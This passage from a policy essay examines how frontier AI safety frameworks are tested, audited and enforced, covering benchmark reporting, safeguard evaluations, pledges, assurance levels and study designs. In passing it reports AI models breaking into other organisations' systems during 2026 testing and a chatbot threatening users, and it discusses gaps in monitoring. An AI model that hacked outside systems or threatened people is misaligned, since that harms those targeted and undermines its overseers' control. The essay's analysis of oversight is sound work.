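The omissions can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI tested o3 and an older model, o1, on solving problems in virology laboratories, and both scored 59%. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. A regulator who used the easier version to compare a new model with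 one already judged safe, as the EU code allows, could miss an increase in ability.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the test.

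Small tests also produce imprecise scores. Anthropic's report includes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gives no example. Suppose a model answers 26 of 33 such questions correctly, or 79%. If the questions are a random sample of those that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true score runs from about 62% to 89%. A company that reports only the 79% may lead readers to think that a model scoring 70% is clearly weaker, when the difference could easily be luck.

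None of the three reports met the remaining seven items. None included an example question, a full account of how testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a result that would have proved the company's conclusion about risk wrong. A company that doesn't specify such a result can decide what its findings mean after seeing them. This is why drug companies have to specify a trial's main outcome in advance.

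STREAM lets readers judge one test of one model's abilities. A perfect score on the checklist would be good evidence about the hazard, but it would not show whether the company's safeguards reduce that hazard.

### Results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed narrowing that gap by having companies publish safety results for each model both with and without its safeguards. They found that companies rarely published both.

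| | Harmful test tasks completed without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 3% |
| Model B | 4% | 3% |

If a company published only the second column, the models would look equally safe, even though Model A would be far more useful to a thief who stole the weights and removed the safeguards. If it published only the first, Model A would look too dangerous to release, even though its safeguards might be working well.

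The difference between the columns estimates the safeguards' effect. It compares the same model with and without them, so there is no need to find a similar comparison group. Of all the evidence these rules and standards call for, this bears most directly on whether a safeguard lowers the hazard. As with any test of a safeguard, the estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the attack. The comparison also can't show whether the company built the safeguards because of the framework.

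To produce the first column, developers also have to run the model with its protections reduced. OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this when their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

### Pledges at Buckingham Palace and the White House

On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, followed by confidential talks. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff took part.

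Most of the principles are very general, such as that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". The supporting detail is a little more specific. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a statement that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that the text also calls for a way to appeal to a person against the most serious decisions involving AI, in areas such as health, justice, education and security. An outsider could check whether a company offers such an appeal much more easily than whether it has been prudent.

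The Foundation intended the principles as values against which companies and governments can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation. No published account of them mentions a requirement for evidence, and nobody checks compliance. Supporters see them as a starting point. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers now had to put them into practice by testing, verifying and monitoring systems as they change (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed them, but argued that after the recent cyberattacks companies can't go on as if they alone decide what happens. As Thesis9 points out, campaigners could still quote the principles at a company that breaks them, and this may be their main practical use.

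In the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to an independent board committee that would review reports on these controls. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the agreement. President Trump said at the time that it was "very hard" for somebody to come in from outside and examine such complex models, although the agreement relies on outside evaluators.

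LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the government's AI task force has since set deadlines. Companies should have internal safety teams and agreements with third-party evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. According to LaCasse, nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The deadlines only cover whether these four things exist. By February the public may learn that six companies have review committees, but the deadlines don't require anyone to check whether a committee has changed a decision.

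In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it left some questions unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm. None of them cited evidence on whether similar commitments had worked before. The 2023 White House commitments were an obvious precedent to examine, but the study of them measured only what companies disclosed.

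### Four levels of assurance

How much the White House's outside evaluations reveal will depend on what the evaluators can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What the auditor does | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines mainly one system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, proposed as the minimum for all frontier AI |
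| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers its systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

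Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At level 1, an auditor might read the policy and test the monitor on one system. At level 2, she might interview staff and compare a list of monitored agents with the company's computing records, which could reveal agents the monitor had missed. At level 4, she would have to be able to detect a second set of computers that the company was hiding, which nobody knows how to do reliably at an acceptable cost.

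The second level would have been useful in 2026. Anthropic did not run its classifiers on its contractors' conversations, and OpenAI did not run its monitors on its hacking tests. Both gaps were outside the public product, so an auditor who examined only the product could have given either company a clean report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal use of models, information security and how managers make safety decisions.

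They also want audit findings to expire. A developer can change a model, its software or its safeguards within days, so each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and automated checks on the rest, with extra reviews after a major release or incident.

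A higher level gives more confidence that the auditor's findings are true, but the findings may still concern only early links in the chain. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company follows its framework to the letter, even if the framework does nothing to reduce harm. Brundage and colleagues partly guard against this by having auditors compare practices with outside standards as well as with the company's own policy, but nobody has yet shown that those standards reduce harm either.

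### Access, payment and independence

Most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information and products that anyone can buy. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give evaluators more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Readers of a favourable report therefore can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems or wasn't allowed to look for them.

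Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and a detailed report on a weakness could help an attacker. One proposed solution is to let a few auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. Another is to have an AI system summarise documents that the auditor can't read. She would then have to trust the summary, and if the developer's own model wrote it, she would be relying on the system she is auditing.

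The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who is too critical may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure, because an evaluator whose reputation depends on early access to new models could still lose that access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want a body to accredit and discipline auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

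The field is small and people move around within it, which makes it harder to find an auditor with no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for anyone moving between an AI company and an audit role, in either direction. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would be natural candidates for the new audit work. Of the Carnegie report's contributors, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties don't make either group's arguments wrong, and few people outside the field would know enough to make those arguments.

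There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire their own environmental auditors. In a randomised experiment on 473 of these factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) assigned auditors at random to about half, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

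The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether payment, random assignment or rechecking mattered most. The factories also faced a regulator with legal limits to enforce, so an honest reading had consequences. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but there are still so few qualified evaluators that random assignment would often pick one who had already worked for the developer.

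## How much evidence to require, and which comparisons AI frameworks would allow

None of the main rules on frontier AI requires developers to prove that their frameworks reduce harm. Among people who say they want evidence-based policy, some think governments should wait for much better evidence before they impose anything costly, while others think waiting is partly why the evidence doesn't exist.

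### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting too early and acting too late. If a government acts early on a measure that doesn't work, the companies and officials who have organised their work around it may resist replacing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from an earlier edition of Bengio's report that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities advanced suddenly.

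Waiting for evidence makes more sense when small harms give warning of large ones. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out in 2024 that direct evidence of an AI catastrophe could come only from a catastrophe. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had recently vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write and keep safety commitments. He said the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

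### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar for evidence can delay action on real risks. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the climate sceptic Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

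These examples show that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is misuse, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right.

Their argument about missing evidence is harder to answer. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A lack of evidence may therefore be partly due to a lack of rules. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, but nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

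Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

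They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that contain several of the others.

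### What counts as credible evidence

The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote in 2024 that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. Casper and colleagues found the article's recommendations too vague to act on and objected that it didn't list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group published a paper in *Science* that discloses such ties and makes more specific proposals.

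In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), a Stanford HAI interview about the *Science* paper, Bommasani says an immediate challenge is to decide what counts as credible evidence. Health officials often expect randomised trials, while economic officials also accept forecasts. He wants governments to speed up evidence gathering so that a lack of evidence doesn't stop them from acting. For example, they could encourage developers to let outsiders test models before release and to publish the terms of the tests, including how much time and access the testers had. They could also legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

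These proposals overlap heavily with the 15 measures. In both, early rules are meant to produce information, and a burdensome restriction needs more evidence than a reporting duty. They differ more in emphasis than in the first steps they recommend for government, and neither explains how much evidence a given restriction should need.

The choice of evidence also depends on who brings it to the regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) classifies the evidence cited in public comments on US federal AI policy. It distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to their preferred policy, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the range of options. A regulator that hears mostly from advocates may get plenty of evidence but not the evidence it needs to compare the options.

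### The case for a demanding standard

The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean anything, because there is no past data to check them against.

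An untested framework can also do damage. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, takes a lot of computing power, which would be wasted if the monitors didn't work. A framework can falsely reassure people, as the Nimrod safety case did, or displace a better rule. The carmakers' braking pledge may have made regulation seem less urgent, and members of Responsible Care received fewer planned inspections without polluting less.

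Process rules have these problems too. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making developers register their models "practically negligible", and for registration alone that is probably true. But the chemical industry certified its members' management processes for years without any measurable effect on emissions. Requiring developers to report produces useful evidence only if someone has worked out beforehand what they need to record.

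### Bradford Hill's graded standard

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill is best known for listing nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. He ended *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) with the separate problem of when to act. He thought scientists should judge evidence without regard to what depends on it, but that people deciding whether to act need "differential standards".

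Hill thought slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because a mistake would do no great harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a workplace oil that probably causes cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel in their homes that they disliked, or give up cigarettes and fatty food.

A demanding standard of evidence can still be met. Hill cited 36 studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, and death rates from the disease that were nine or ten times as high in smokers as in non-smokers. He also warned that asking for very strong evidence didn't mean answering every critic before acting. The doctor who opposed action on tobacco before Congress that same year was asking for evidence that already existed.

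Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, interpret the passage as an early form of cost-benefit analysis, though they admit that this reads a lot into a few paragraphs. They point out that keeping things as they are is also a decision. They criticise both regulators who wait for statistical proof of harm and precautionary rules that restrict something until it is proven safe, because in each case a lack of evidence determines the outcome. They also think Hill chose his first example badly, since it ignored what pregnant women wanted. The example shows that the harm from acting wrongly can be as easy to misjudge as the risk.

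Under Hill's standard, a government would need only slight evidence to require AI developers to keep an incident log, but very strong evidence to order a long pause. This resembles the distinction between process and substantive rules, except that a rule's cost determines how much evidence it needs. An expensive process rule, such as a continuous outside audit, would need better evidence than a trivial restriction.

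### Putting numbers on the standard

Suppose a severe event would cause a loss *L* and has a probability *p* of happening in a given year. A measure that cuts this probability by a fraction *f* prevents an expected loss of *f* × *p* × *L* each year. If the measure costs *C* a year, it is worth taking when

*f* × *p* × *L* > *C*

The table applies this to two measures, with invented numbers. The loss is $1 trillion, including a value for the lives lost, and its annual probability is 1%.

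| | Yearly cost (*C*) | Cut in probability (*f*) | Expected loss prevented each year | Lowest *p* at which it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | $20 million | 1% | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Pause in training the most capable models | $20 billion | 50% | $5 billion | 4% |

The disclosure duty is worth adopting even though it does very little, and would be even if the event were five times less likely. The pause is far more effective but fails the test unless *p* is above 4%. People who agree on every other number could still disagree about the pause, because nobody can tell an annual probability of 1% from one of 5%. By the rule of three, ruling out probabilities above 4% would take about 75 years without an event.

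The fraction *f* has to be calculated relative to what would have happened without the measure. Suppose the disclosure duty persuades a legislature to drop another rule that would have cut the probability by 5%. The duty then raises the probability by a net 4% of its value, which adds $400 million a year in expected losses. A sceptic who worries about displaced rules is therefore worried that *f* might be negative.

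The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. A government could reasonably pay more than $10 billion to avoid that risk of catastrophe, especially if the loss couldn't be reversed. British offshore law already requires operators to take precautions even when they cost somewhat more than the expected harm they prevent.

### When more evidence is worth buying

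More evidence is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that *p* is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. Her average estimate of 2.8% is below 4%, so she wouldn't order the pause. But if a study showed that *p* was 10%, the pause would prevent $50 billion in expected losses at a cost of $20 billion, for a net gain of $30 billion. She has a 20% chance of learning this, so a study that settled the question in time would be worth up to $6 billion.

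The same study would be worth nothing for deciding on the disclosure duty, because the duty passes the test at either probability. Evidence about *f* might help. If the duty is equally likely to cut the probability by 2% or not at all, the average cut is still 1% and the duty still passes. Finding out that it did nothing would save $20 million a year, and there is a 50% chance of that finding, so settling the question is worth up to $10 million a year.

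Real studies are worth less than this because their results are imprecise and take time. If *p* really is 10%, the world faces the full risk while the regulator waits.

These numbers also support Casper and colleagues' main argument. If the disclosure duty had a 1% chance of producing the evidence that settled whether to pause, that chance alone would be worth $60 million, three times the duty's cost. But disclosures have no such value if they couldn't change anyone's estimate of *p*.

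The if-then commitments in most frontier safety frameworks are another way to handle uncertainty about *p*. Transformer recommended them because people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they do. But Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a clear test result is evidence only about *p* and doesn't show whether the promised safeguard works.

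### Four comparisons

A randomised trial of whole frameworks isn't practical with about a dozen developers, but researchers could make smaller comparisons. The numbers of observations are rough estimates.

| Comparison | Outcome | Comparison group | Main threat | Likely observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment in a test of one component | Success at a harmless stand-in task, or planted problems that staff catch | People or tasks without the component | The test may differ from real use | Hundreds of people or tasks |
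| Audits in random order | Flaws that outside testers find | Developers still waiting for an audit | Developers prepare early | About 12 developers, or perhaps 100 teams within them |
| Laws with different start dates | Incidents per unit of use | Developers that the law doesn't yet cover | The same developers fall under most of the laws | About 12 developers and a few dates |
| Before-and-after series | Complaints or break-ins per unit of use | The developer's own earlier trend | Models and users change at the same time | 24 to 48 monthly figures per developer |

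### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory shows what random assignment can contribute. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who measured the results didn't know who had used AI.

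Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hill complained that researchers far too often infer "no difference" from "no significant difference", and that inference would be wrong here because the 95% range for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the novices' chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

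The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

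Other results suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had registered in advance.

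*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that regulators require a review whenever uplift exceeds a set ratio. If that ratio were 1.5, a regulator who used the central estimate of 1.42 would not order a review, while one who used the upper limit of 2.62 would. Regulators therefore have to specify which figure counts. If only a statistically significant increase counts, a developer could avoid a review by running a trial too small to detect an increase.

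The trial also can't show the worst a model could do. The novices had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for analysis. A skilled user might have got more help, and newer models may be more useful. But the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

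*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this kind of test altogether. After trying a protocol on volunteers, the research team concluded that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, partly because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But developers' frameworks depend on yes-or-no decisions, so someone has to estimate the size of the effect and its margin of error. Description is still useful, and the record of intermediate steps was one of the more informative parts of Hong and colleagues' trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that a trial may not find.

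The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers. A third group using the same models with classifiers on would have shown how much the classifiers reduce the help a novice gets.

Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people, which costs much less. To test its new rule on when staff must pause an activity after a serious alert, OpenAI could plant 400 harmless simulated break-ins and randomly assign half to the old procedure and half to the new one. If staff stopped 50% of the break-ins under the old procedure and 65% under the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would be about 5 to 25 percentage points. The result could be too favourable if staff worked out which alerts were drills.

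### Audits in random order

Few evaluators are qualified to audit frontier developers, so some developers will have to wait. A government could use a lottery to decide which developers are audited first, as American regulators have done with workplace inspections, and compare the audited developers with those still waiting.

With 12 developers, such a comparison could detect a large effect on something that happens often. Suppose the lottery picks six to be audited in the first year, and outside testers attack all 12 developers' systems at the start and end of that year. If the audits had no effect, the chance that all six audited developers would improve more than each of the other six is one in 924. A smaller or less consistent effect would separate the groups less clearly, and the comparison could not show whether audits prevent rare catastrophes.

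The auditors shouldn't supply the outcome data, because they will uncover problems that nobody had recorded, and the audited developers would then seem to get worse. Inspectors who make firms keep fuller injury logs have the same effect. Developers that know their audit is coming may also fix problems early, which would make the audits look less effective than they are. The government could limit this by keeping the order of the audits secret until shortly before each one.

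Choosing teams or products by lottery within each developer would give more observations, but a fix for one would often reach the others.

### Laws that start on different dates

When a rule takes effect for different groups at different times, researchers can compare the change in a group it has just started to cover with the change in groups it doesn't cover yet, a design called staggered difference-in-differences. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI's economic effects, notes that such natural experiments are more realistic than trials, but that researchers often lack the detailed data to understand what caused the effect.

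*When Less Is More* (2026) uses the design to study a company that told employees to make 200 queries to an AI assistant, then lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches. The analysis compares each employee with themselves over time and removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month. The researchers also checked that the branches had followed similar trends before the change and that branch characteristics did not predict when each one switched. They treated the 42 branches, rather than the many employees, as the units when calculating the margin of error, because people in the same branch share local conditions.

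The same caution applies to AI developers. Twelve developers observed for three years provide 432 monthly figures, but still only 12 developers.

The comparison can also go wrong if researchers use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Suppose a law makes one developer's incidents fall by two a month from January, and another's fall by two a month from July, when the law first applies to it. Researchers who compare the two after July will find no difference, even though the law is reducing incidents at both. They need to compare each developer with others that the law does not yet cover.

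The AI laws allow few useful comparisons. The requirements in California, New York and Illinois start on different dates, but the largest developers operate in all three states. A developer that changes its practices for California will probably use the same ones in New York. Smaller companies that the laws don't cover are a possible comparison group, but they have less capable models and fewer users.

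Companies also don't change their conduct on the day a law starts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its programmers to use AI, compared each programmer's output before and after the month they first used it. In a simulation that lined programmers up by the date of the company's order instead, the jump in output became a gradual rise, because they had started at different times. Researchers studying AI laws would likewise need to know when each developer adopted each practice. They would then be estimating the effect of the practice, and would need separate evidence that the law caused developers to adopt it.

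### Before-and-after series

A developer can compare its own record before and after a change without waiting for a lottery or a law. A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable, however, because the record may already have been improving. Suppose complaints about sexualised images are falling by 2% a month, from 100 per million images to about 78 after a year. The developer then adds a filter, and a year later the figure is 50. That is a fall of 36%, but the figure would have fallen to about 62 without the filter if the earlier trend had continued, so the filter's apparent effect is a reduction of about 19%.

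Even that estimate assumes the trend would have continued. A new model or a change in who uses the product could change the trend. Developers also often add safeguards after an unusually bad month, when some improvement is likely anyway. Tracking complaints that the filter can't affect would help reveal a change in use.

The developer also has to choose its measures in advance. If it tracks 20 independent measures and a framework affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement by luck. A developer that chooses which measure to publish after seeing the results can report that improvement as a success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that funders require researchers to preregister their plans, and that government AI institutes keep secure registries of results from different developers. The institutes could also keep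 a secure record of the measures each developer chose in advance.

For common harms and minor security failures, two years of monthly figures before a change and two years after it could be enough to detect a large effect. Developers have to start recording before the change takes effect. Illinois doesn't require audits until 2028, so developers that started in January 2027 would have at least a year of figures from before the requirement.
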